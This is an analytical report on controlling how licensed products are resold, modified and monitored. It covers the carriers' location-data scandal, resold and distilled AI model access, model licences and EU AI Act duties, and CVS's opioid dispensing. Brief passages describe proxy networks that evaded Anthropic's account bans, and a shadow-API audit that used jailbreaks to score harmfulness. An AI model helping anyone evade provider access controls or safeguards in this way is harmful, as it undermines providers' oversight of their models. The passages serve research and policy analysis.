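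Officers who used the product were supposed to have legal authority, such as a warrant. Securus asked them to upload a document and tick a box to certify that the document gave them permission to look up the phone. The system returned the location immediately, whatever the document was. Cory Hutcheson, a sheriff in Missouri, uploaded his health and car insurance policies and pages from sheriff training materials. He made thousands of requests and located hundreds of people without valid authority. In November 2018 he pleaded guilty to fraud and identity theft.

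Hutcheson was also in breach, since he lied about his authority. But he was a real sheriff, and Securus did run the prison call service that AT&T had approved, so better identity checks at sign-up would not have stopped either of them.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against T-Mobile identifies another company in the chain between T-Mobile and Hutcheson, 3Cinteractive, which bought access from LocationSmart and supplied Securus. A customer's location could therefore pass from T-Mobile to LocationSmart, 3Cinteractive, Securus and finally the sheriff. The only check on the sheriff's reason for the request was a tick box.

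Bounty hunters got phone locations through a different chain of companies. In the United States, bail bond companies guarantee defendants' bail and may hire bounty hunters to find those who miss court. MicroBilt, a service company supplied by Zumigo, had applied for T-Mobile data in 2016 without indicating that it would share locations with anyone else. In January 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that firms in the bail industry were selling and reselling people's locations with little or no oversight. Its reporter had paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone. T-Mobile could not identify the improper requests in its own records because the misuse "was masked as a permissible use".

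### What the carriers did after the first reports

In July 2017, ten months before the press reported on Securus, T-Mobile learned that somebody was tracking phones for bail bond companies without the owners' consent. It eventually identified LocateUrCell as the source, a service it had approved to help people find their own lost phones. T-Mobile gave each approved service an identification code to attach to its requests, and LocateUrCell had used the same code for finding lost phones and for the secret tracking.

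In September T-Mobile gave LocationSmart 24 hours to explain. It learned only then that LocationSmart had already cut off LocateUrCell for failing to produce records of consent. T-Mobile asked LocationSmart for assurances and reminded it of its duty to report such problems. When the MicroBilt story broke more than a year later, T-Mobile still had no way to tell approved requests from improper ones.

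The New York Times reported on Securus and Hutcheson on 10 May 2018. T-Mobile cut off Securus and 3Cinteractive the next day, and AT&T cut off Securus the same month, but both carriers kept selling locations to other companies. In June AT&T announced that it would phase out the trade except for services with a public benefit, such as emergency response and fraud prevention. It worked on a stronger consent check but never launched it. In October T-Mobile told the aggregators that it would not renew their contracts. AT&T decided to end its programme completely only after the MicroBilt story. T-Mobile's sales stopped 275 days after the New York Times report, and AT&T's stopped after 323 days.

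AT&T had also tried to investigate Securus, which refused to cooperate. The FCC treated the refusal as evidence that AT&T had disclosed the data to a company over which it had little or no control. AT&T's contracts with the aggregators required them to cover AT&T's losses from privacy claims, but provided no compensation for the people whose locations had leaked.

In a 2024 statement quoted in The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data*, AT&T objected that the FCC was holding it responsible for another company's breach of contract, ignoring its immediate response, and punishing it for supporting services such as emergency medical alerts. Verizon, another of the carriers, said that one bad actor had obtained information about very few customers, and that the company had quickly cut off the fraudster and shut down the programme.

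AT&T was right that Securus had broken its terms. A sudden shutdown could also have left a patient or a stranded driver without help, which is a fair reason to keep emergency services connected. But it does not explain why dozens of other companies kept their access for months, when AT&T knew it could not tell a genuine consent record from a false one. Under US law, carriers also keep their duty when they delegate it. In a press release about the fines, the FCC said all four carriers it investigated had kept their programmes running without reasonable safeguards after they learned of the misuse.

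### The fines and the Supreme Court

In April 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint, by then part of T-Mobile, $12 million. Each fine depended partly on how many organisations had kept their access after a 30-day grace period, and for how long. T-Mobile reduced its proposed fine by $11.55 million by showing that the FCC had counted eight organisations twice and got some cut-off dates wrong. Basing fines for careless resale on the number of organisations and the length of their access is sensible, because it gives the seller a reason to cut off doubtful customers quickly.

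The carriers paid and then went to court, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against AT&T and Verizon in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FCC could issue such orders without a jury because they "did not create an obligation to pay". If a company does not pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it must prove the whole case to a jury from the beginning. In the meantime, the FCC cannot charge interest or use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.

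Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) explains that companies had long treated the FCC's orders as demanding immediate payment, but the government conceded during the case that they could wait for further litigation before paying, without legal consequences. Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, found this unfair to the carriers. The orders stated that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and the government changed its position only after AT&T and Verizon had paid more than $100 million.

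The Court left open whether the carriers could get their money back, and all of them have tried. In August it refused to reconsider Verizon's case (Betz, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund*). On 7 December it rejected T-Mobile's attempt to recover $92 million for itself and Sprint (Neenan, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund*). A federal appeals court will hear AT&T's claim on 2 February 2027. The FCC opposes that refund (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*), although its chairman, Brendan Carr, dissented from the original fine.

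The ruling may make the FCC's fines harder to collect. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for Congress, suggests that more companies may refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department decides to sue. Litigation is expensive and bad for a company's reputation, so some will presumably still pay.

Even a fine that a company pays can come too late to protect anyone. Hutcheson ran his searches between 2014 and 2017, and the FCC issued its fines in 2024. The carriers had the power to suspend any buyer's access, so they could have acted much sooner.

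### Resold access to AI models

An AI provider's customers can resell access to its models in much the same way. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around this restriction by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

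According to Anthropic, the companies used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

Anthropic says that such companies get access through commercial proxy services, which resell it on a large scale. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to spot. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

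Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages roughly 700 each, which is low for a business customer, so a limit on each account would have missed much of this traffic unless the limit was very low. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same request. It has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says are the routes people most often exploited to set up false accounts.

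The resale breached Anthropic's terms, and the false accounts belonged to outsiders posing as legitimate customers. Anthropic therefore needs better identity checks at sign-up and a way to detect sharing afterwards.

This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors' conduct. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It has not published enough of this evidence for outsiders to check the identifications. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips to China, which it already supported.

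Anthropic's main safety argument is that models built this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model they copy. This is plausible, because a model trained on Claude's answers to programming questions would not necessarily learn which dangerous requests Claude refuses. But Anthropic gives no test results for the three companies' models, so its account does not show how large the effect is.

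Closing an account also cannot retrieve the answers it has already collected, just as cutting off Securus could not take back the locations a sheriff had already obtained. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Paying for one model and getting another

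Independent researchers have also found a market in resold access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an audit of what it calls shadow APIs, services that use their own credentials to sell access to well-known models in places where the provider does not, without documenting how they reach the provider. The audit excluded cloud platforms and other resellers that disclose their route.

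The researchers started with the code that accompanied papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow service. They then searched for other code that used the same services, and ended up with 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

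They tested three of the 17, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. On each service they checked eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 combinations. In their main test, they asked each model a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. In another three, the model appeared to be the right one, but its answers were unusually far from the official version's. On two of the services, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 resembled a small open-weight model.

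The researchers checked the method's accuracy on services they had set up themselves. It was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service in 3 per cent of tests. If all 24 combinations had been honest, that error rate would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 failures are probably real. These results may not be typical of the other 14 services, which the researchers did not test.

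A model could pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers used it directly from Google. It answered only about 37 per cent correctly through each of the three shadow services, although the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The researchers could not establish why the score dropped.

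The shadow services gave more harmful answers than the official services in some tests and less harmful answers in others. The researchers tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests, and scored the answers for harmfulness. Under one jailbreak, Gemini scored 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the shadow services. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one of the shadow services, which is double but still very low. The Gemini result may matter more, because a safety researcher who used a shadow service could conclude that the model was safer than it really was.

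Companies that build products on resold access have a similar problem. A deployer may choose a model because the provider has published good safety results for it, then unknowingly serve its customers a different model that nobody has tested. If a customer complains to the provider about a dangerous answer, the provider may find no record of the answer because its model didn't produce it.

Zhang and colleagues say that sellers breach providers' terms, which forbid customers to resell their API credentials. A seller that substitutes a cheaper model also cheats its customers. The researchers are more sympathetic to the buyers, since official access can be expensive or unavailable, and they do not treat using a shadow service as misconduct in itself. They object when a paper attributes its results to a named model without evidence that this model produced them.

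### What each remedy would have caught

The carriers already had some of the usual remedies for careless resale, which makes the location case a useful test of them.

| Remedy | Did the carriers have it? | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clauses | Yes, through contracts at each link | Nothing by themselves. They made the secret tracking a breach, but did not reveal it |
| Named end users | Only as far as the service companies | Securus would have had to list sheriffs, and MicroBilt its customers in the bail industry, or leave them out and risk discovery |
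| Audit rights | Yes | Possibly all three service companies, if auditors had asked a sample of phone owners whether they had consented |
| Traceable credentials | Partly: T-Mobile's codes identified the approved service but not the person searching | Hutcheson's thousands of searches, if he had needed a login issued by the carrier |
| Ban on resale | No | The aggregators' whole business, along with useful services that depended on it |

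Flow-down clauses are still worth having, because without one a seller may have no grounds for cutting off a customer's customer. The carriers' version gave them no practical way to make Securus answer questions. A better clause would require each buyer to get its customers to agree in writing that the original licensor may inspect their records and suspend their access directly. AT&T could then have insisted on seeing Securus's records without relying on an aggregator. An AI provider could use the same clause with a software company that buys access to a model and resells it to hospitals.

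A requirement to name end users is hard to meet. An aggregator may not want to give its customer list to a supplier that could start selling to those customers itself. A deployer with a million users cannot sensibly name them all, and most users would not want to be named. The requirement is more reasonable for businesses that receive direct access to the model and could resell it. OpenAI's renewed approval requirement targets much the same group.

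The carriers' audits show that a right to audit is of little use if auditors check the wrong things. T-Mobile assessed its aggregators in 2016 and 2018, and said that both times it found the aggregators were obtaining consent properly. AT&T disclosed two audits that found both aggregators had broken security requirements and some consent records might be incomplete. Neither carrier discovered Securus's tracking product through these audits. Auditors would have had a better chance of finding it if they had telephoned fifty people named in the consent records to check that they had consented.

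Credentials work only if the licensee cannot use them for other purposes. LocateUrCell and Securus attached approved codes to unapproved requests, so T-Mobile's records looked normal. If officers had needed personal logins from the carrier, Securus could not have hidden their requests among those for inmates' calls. Criminals can still steal personal logins, as they did with data brokers' accounts. Issuing them also costs money, so a carrier would probably want to do it only for the most sensitive searches.

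A complete ban on resale would have made the carriers sell directly to roadside assistance firms and medical alert services. Each carrier had fewer than a hundred buyers, so this was probably manageable, though small firms might have found it harder to get a contract. Direct sales would have given AT&T a contract with Securus but would not have revealed what Securus was doing with the data. A ban also needs enforcement. AI providers already forbid the resale of credentials, but the shadow services have found plenty of customers.

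The carrier could have texted each phone's owner to ask whether she agreed to the search, a simpler check that might have worked better than any of these. The FCC listed direct verification of consent among the steps AT&T could have taken. The texts would have exposed LocateUrCell, Securus and MicroBilt almost immediately, because the owners had not agreed to anything. With this check in place, police with a warrant could not have used the system without alerting the suspect, but they could have taken the warrant to the carrier.

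AI providers usually have no equivalent person to ask, because no single person's consent makes a use acceptable. But a provider receives the whole request through its API, whereas a carrier saw only a phone number and a consent record. This advantage is smaller when a proxy mixes many customers' requests together, and it disappears with open-weight models, which people sometimes pass on without the original licence terms.

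A provider that sells access through an API could publish a list of authorised resellers and require each one to disclose which model it is serving. An honest buyer could then quickly check whether a seller is authorised, and a conference could ask authors to state where they got their access. Buyers in countries where the provider refuses to sell would still have a reason to use the shadow services, so the provider would also have to keep looking for the accounts that supply them.

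## Setting terms for those who modify the model

Unlike an honest reseller, a fine-tuner passes on a different model from the one it bought, and the provider wrote its usage policy with the original in mind. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a fine-tuner can weaken the original's safeguards without meaning to. They add that society needs fine-tuners, because the companies that build large models lack the time and specialist knowledge to adapt them for every hospital and insurer. A licensor therefore needs terms that permit this kind of adaptation, and the terms it can set depend mostly on whose computers do the training.

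### Where the training happens

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, the customer uploads its examples and the provider keeps the resulting weights. The provider can inspect the examples, run its usual safety tests on the modified model, watch the traffic and switch the model off. The contract mainly has to permit all this, which is hard if the examples are medical claims that the insurer has promised to keep private. A sensible compromise would let the provider scan the examples automatically but restrict when its staff may read them, and would give the customer access to the new model only after it passes the tests.

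The European Commission (2025) says in guidelines on the EU's AI Act that control of the weights may help determine who legally counts as having modified a model. A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer and keeps the weights could therefore count as the modifier.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the provider can control their use only through the licence. The licence has to work even on people the provider has never dealt with, because fine-tuners build on each other's work. For example, IBM released a language model called Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 further models back to it, across five generations. Only 18 of these were built directly on IBM's model, so most started from other people's versions.

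### Licences that forbid uses

Some providers attach behavioural-use clauses to their models, which let people use, change and share a model except for listed purposes, such as harassment or writing malicious software. Licences built around these clauses are often called Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. They usually also include a flow-down clause. The licence for Google's Gemma models, as quoted by Laufer and colleagues, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement.

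*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Only about 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1 per cent had behavioural-use clauses, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences, which allow any use. The licences for Meta's Llama models forbid some uses, but those for Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen models mostly do not, so a developer who dislikes the terms of one model can often pick another.

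McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that helps people write such licences. The site requires ten clauses and offers fifteen more. Users created 308 licences in 14 months, and they tended to add clauses against disinformation but leave out those about warfare and bodily harm. The researchers suspect that people find it easier to imagine a text generator writing fake news than injuring someone. If so, users' choices reflect the harms they could picture at the time, which may be a problem as people connect the same models to robots.

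The wording varies even where the aim is the same. The licence for BigScience's models forbids using them "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Llama's policy forbids people to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment. Gemma's policy forbids generating content that may harm people, including content that encourages hatred. A company that builds a bullying filter for schools might use a model to write thousands of nasty messages to train the filter. Nobody receives the messages, so the company is not harassing anyone, but on a literal reading it may be breaking Gemma's rule. A developer who merges two models has to obey both models' restrictions.

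Many open-source programmers object to the idea, because free software traditionally lets people run a program for any purpose. The European Commission takes a middle position. The AI Act excuses providers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model is among the most powerful. The Commission would let a provider keep this exemption even if its licence has restrictions, as long as they are proportionate and aimed at serious risks to safety or rights. A licence that bans commercial use, or charges companies once they have enough users, does not qualify.

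### What happens to the terms downstream

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence label on each fine-tuned model with that of the model it came from. The labels differed in 15 per cent of 320,065 pairs, and most changes went from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. Gemma's licence forbids sexual chatbots, among other things, but developers who changed it most often chose MIT or Apache 2.0, open-source licences with no such rule. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

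Another possible explanation is inattention, and the same study contains some evidence for it. About 30 per cent of the derived models had a description containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Someone who lets software describe a model may not have thought much about its licence either.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced AI models into the software that uses them. They collected records on 1.6 million models and focused on about 9,000 popular ones. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that named these models, and checked that the code ran them. This left about 140,000 projects. In 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because the project had a permissive licence without the model's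 restrictions. Most of the conflicts involved licences written specifically for AI models, which often contain behavioural-use clauses.

The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The researchers found conflicts in only 3.2 per cent of links when they applied the rules behind the EU's own licensing tool, and in 1.1 per cent when they used an earlier academic set of rules. Both sets were made for ordinary software and overlook restrictions on use, so they surely miss some real conflicts. But the 35.5 per cent may include projects that did nothing wrong. Many programs contain only a line of code that fetches a model from Hugging Face by name. The programmer's MIT licence covers her own code, and anyone who runs it gets the weights from Hugging Face, where the original terms still apply. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often projects leave out the original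 terms than of how often someone breaks them.

The third audit is useful because it looked at licences that forbid no uses. MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD require people who pass on the work to keep the licence text and copyright notice, and little else. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application, in which all three were labelled with one of these licences. Of the models, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Where a model did have the required licence documentation, only 5.75 per cent of the applications built on it kept the notice. Yet 74.2 per cent of the applications had the required documentation for their own code.

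This audit did not test behavioural-use clauses, but its results make carelessness a more likely explanation for why developers drop them. A developer gains almost nothing by leaving out an MIT notice, yet most leave it out. Some of those who dropped Gemma's terms presumably wanted to escape them. The audits do not show how many, because they compared labels and files and did not cover developers' motives.

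They also did not observe what anyone used a model for. A clinic could relabel a Llama model and use it to sort appointments without harming anybody, and a fraudster could keep every licence file in place. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking compliance with these clauses are "severely lacking". Software can find a model inside a program, but it can't easily identify what the program is for.

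If Gemma's terms are binding, a fine-tuner who republishes a Gemma model under an MIT label breaches them. But a developer who then downloads it and builds a sexual chatbot for adults has obeyed every term she was shown. Pursuing her would be unfair and probably futile. Hugging Face could do more good by checking the label when someone uploads a model, since the uploader often names the parent model. An automatic warning that the parent's licence does not allow an MIT label would catch people who mislabel models through carelessness, who may well be the majority. People who want to get rid of the terms could avoid the warning by not naming the parent.

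### Whether the terms bind anyone

All this assumes that a court would enforce the terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that it would, at least under US law.

A copyright licence gives permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so nobody needs a licence for something that has no owner. Henderson and Lemley argue that a company probably cannot hold copyright in model weights, because a court could see them as a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Copyright probably does not protect the outputs either, and AI companies generally do not claim to own them.

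A company could still argue that the user agreed to a contract, but someone working with a fourth-generation derivative of a model may have agreed to nothing. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley think that the federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks offer companies little extra help. They expect terms that stop customers from building competing models to be even harder to enforce than terms against harmful uses.

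Reportedly, as of late 2024, no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts. Almost all licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion prohibit making sexual pictures of people without their consent, but many people made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that offered this service.

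The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence about the law. A company might not sue because the culprit is anonymous or has no money, or to avoid publicity. Henderson and Lemley answer that these companies are some of the world's largest and can afford lawyers, which is true but doesn't help them find an anonymous uploader. The argument about ownership is stronger, and it doesn't depend on why companies haven't sued.

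Other writers assume the opposite. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues treat the law on putting models into applications as fairly settled, because courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences through copyright. But the comparison between software and models works only if weights resemble the code that programmers write, which is the point in dispute. The European Commission also describes open-source licences for models as using copyright, but it does so to explain who qualifies for an exemption, and it has not ruled on who owns weights.

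Licence terms can be useful even if no court enforces them. A large company's lawyers will usually tell it to obey a licence that might be valid. A provider whose customers fine-tune models on its servers can close an account without proving that it owns anything. Neither legal caution nor account closures do much to stop a determined stranger who has downloaded a copy of the model.

Henderson and Lemley would not simply make the terms enforceable, because they worry that private rules discourage honest research and give companies something like copyright where none should exist. They admit that developers have fewer ways to prevent misuse without such rules, but would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid.

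The EU has now done this for one use. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers anyone who sells a system for this purpose, sells one without reasonable safeguards against it, or uses one to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban applies whatever licence came with the model and whether or not anyone kept the licence text. However, it applies to "systems", which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them. Someone who uploads only modified weights might argue that he has not supplied a system.

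California has tried combining contract with statute. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain providers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to bind their licensees by contract to keep the labelling feature working. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers relying too much on licence terms. But the duty to stop comes from the statute, so it may hold even if the licence alone would not. It is less clear what happens to someone who got a copy from the licensee and never had a licence to revoke.

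### Who should answer for a modified model

A legislature that wants to do more than ban particular uses has to decide who checks a modified model before it causes harm. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches for the EU and the UK.

The law could require the modifier, for example, to test the new model for dangerous abilities and report incidents. The modifier knows what it changed but may not know enough about the original to test the new model properly. There are also a great many modifiers. The 320,065 pairs that Laufer and colleagues studied come from one website, and many are probably the work of hobbyists and students. One day of paperwork for each pair would add up to more than 870 years.

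Alternatively, the law could make the original provider responsible for limiting what others can do to its model. Providers are far fewer than the people who modify their models, and they have more money and expertise. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can reject a risky job. One that releases open weights has to build in any limits before release, and it cannot predict every change others will make. If it feared punishment for those changes, it might stop releasing weights, which would hurt the insurer as much as the fraudster.

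The third approach is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how ordinary liability law applies, without adding new duties. This burdens only the people whose models hurt someone. But liability applies only after the harm, and the victim has to find whoever modified the model and show what went wrong.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties on providers, and preparing narrow duties for modifiers in case the risk remains too high. That order makes sense for models that stay on a provider's servers. But it leaves the hardest cases, powerful open-weight models, until last, since the provider cannot do anything about a copy it has already released.

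Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would give liability law a larger role. They argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules, and so may have to pay for defects. They suggest keeping a copy of the original model to help work out who introduced a defect. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, an investigator can put the same question to both versions. If only the modified version answers badly, that suggests the modifier introduced the defect. The method takes few resources and is fairly convincing, although models can answer the same question differently each time, so the investigator would have to ask many times.

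### The EU's one-third line

The EU has put some duties on modifiers, but only on those who do a very large amount of training. The AI Act gives most duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", meaning whoever is legally responsible for the model. The European Commission says that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

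A hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the original training took about 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. One third of the original training total is 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

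| Further training, at 1,000 tokens per example or document | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 insurance claims with model answers | 5 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 customer conversations | 100 million | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% |
| 100 million medical documents | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2% |
| 5 billion documents of any kind | 5 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

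Even the company with 100 million medical documents would need fifty times as many to reach the threshold. If a modifier does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. In this example, that lowers the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and training on the medical documents would still use less than 4 per cent of that amount.

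A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document its changes and new data, but not the whole model. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the new model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will cross the threshold only in exceptional cases, and it presents the high threshold as a way to let developers innovate.

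There are good reasons for a threshold based on computing. A company can estimate before it starts whether it will cross the threshold, and because the test is relative, it treats people who modify small models much like those who modify large ones. The Commission also thinks that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk. But the amount of training is a poor guide to what somebody taught the model, since the table would look the same if the insurance claims were instructions for fraud.

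Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and offers the result as a chatbot. They argue that if the organisation does not count as a provider, the Act's safety duties for powerful models apply neither to it nor to the original provider, which did not do the fine-tuning, so nobody has to test the new chatbot. By contrast, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that below the threshold the guidelines implicitly leave responsibility with the original provider. If the model is open-weight, however, that provider may not know the modified version exists.

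A modifier can also become a provider by putting its own name on the model, according to Orrick as well as Hacker and Holweg. Hacker and Holweg think a company could avoid this by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". A small firm that names a harmless chatbot after itself might therefore take on duties that the hate-speech organisation avoids.

The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a small amount of training had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The guidelines also do not bind the courts. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies so far, and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. The office will struggle to hold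 such discussions with modifiers it does not know about.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the computing threshold and add a second test based on whether the modification introduces or increases a risk. This would cover the hate-speech chatbot however little training it took. It would also make every modifier consider risk, including the insurer with 5,000 claims, which could no longer tell from arithmetic alone that it was exempt. A legislature could reduce that burden by applying the risk test only to people who publish or sell modified versions of the most powerful models, and by requiring the original provider to supply a standard set of safety tests. The insurer would then have nothing to do, because it keeps its model to itself. A company that sold a modified model would run the safety tests and publish the results next to those for the original, so that buyers could see whether the safeguards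 still worked.

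## Monitoring what licensees do

Test results for a modified model help buyers choose it but don't show how they use it afterwards. Limits on purpose, resale and modification depend on someone noticing when a licensee breaks them. Licensors are often too far from the end user to notice violations themselves, so they make the licensee watch for them. American drug law requires pharmacists to do this, and the government described in detail what can go wrong in its opioid cases against the big pharmacy chains.

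### The pharmacist's duty to refuse

Under US federal rules, pharmacists share the duty to judge a prescription's purpose, and the rules call their part a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription for a controlled drug faces penalties. According to the Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024) against the pharmacy chain CVS, "knowingly" covers wilful blindness, so deliberately avoiding finding out that a prescription is invalid does not protect her.

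In practice the pharmacist has to look for warning signs, or "red flags", resolve each one before she dispenses the drug, and record how she did so. Some red flags concern the drugs, such as a very large dose, or the "trinity" of an opioid, a sedative such as Valium and a muscle relaxant, a combination that strengthens the high and raises the risk of an overdose. Others concern the patient, who may collect opioids from several doctors, ask for more before the last supply should have run out, or pay cash despite having insurance. A doctor who prescribes the same drug at the same dose to patient after patient is also a red flag.

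All of these can have innocent explanations. A cancer patient may need a very high dose, and someone in the countryside may drive two hours to see a specialist. So the pharmacist reads the patient's history, searches the state's database of controlled prescriptions and, if necessary, calls the doctor, whose office may not answer in the evening or at the weekend. If she cannot resolve the doubt, she must refuse to fill the prescription.

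### A fifteen-minute clock

CVS has more than 9,000 pharmacies and fills over a billion prescriptions a year. In December 2024 the Justice Department joined a whistleblower's case against the company. The department alleged that since 2013 CVS had filled thousands of invalid prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs and billed federal health programmes for many of them.

Much of the complaint is about time. CVS allegedly set its staffing budgets by timing selected pharmacists on each task, without checking whether they did it properly. If a store filled fewer prescriptions than expected, CVS cut its staff hours, which left the remaining staff even busier. When a customer wanted a prescription within fifteen minutes, the entry on the pharmacist's screen turned yellow as the deadline approached and red once it passed. Bonuses depended partly on how many prescriptions a pharmacist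 filled and partly on surveys that asked customers about the wait.

After 2012 CVS excluded controlled drugs from its volume target, but the target could still discourage pharmacists from checking those prescriptions. A pharmacist who spent twenty minutes trying to reach a doctor about an oxycodone prescription had twenty minutes less for the prescriptions that counted towards the target.

In 2018 CVS tried a checklist for some high-risk opioids. Pharmacists had to record the dose, the diagnosis, any red flags, and whether they had searched the state database and contacted the doctor. Many of the pharmacists who took part saw the benefit, according to the complaint, but CVS dropped the checklist after estimating that it would add $11 million to its labour costs.

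### What head office knew

Howard Diamond ran pain clinics in Texas. The Justice Department alleged that CVS staff reported him 13 times between 2014 and July 2017 to the head office team that handled such reports. In August 2015 a pharmacist wrote in a patient's file that she could not fill Diamond's opioid prescriptions. CVS pharmacies then filled another 8,446 of his prescriptions. Staff at one store noticed that he had prescribed controlled drugs for a patient who was already dead, then filled 156 more of his prescriptions for controlled drugs.

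In June 2017 the head office team recommended blocking him, but a CVS medical director left the choice to individual pharmacists. The company did not stop filling his prescriptions until some weeks after a grand jury indicted him. He pleaded guilty in 2018 and received a 20-year sentence.

A pharmacist who met one of Diamond's patients for the first time would have known little of this. CVS analysed doctors' prescribing at head office but allegedly did not show pharmacists the results. Pharmacists could not use its software to warn other branches about a doctor or to tell them that they had refused a prescription. In one case a pharmacist stopped filling a woman's morphine prescriptions because her son appeared to be crushing and taking the tablets in the shop's toilet. The woman went to a different CVS. When CVS took over the pharmacies in Target stores, it dropped the blocks that Target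 had placed on certain doctors, including Diamond.

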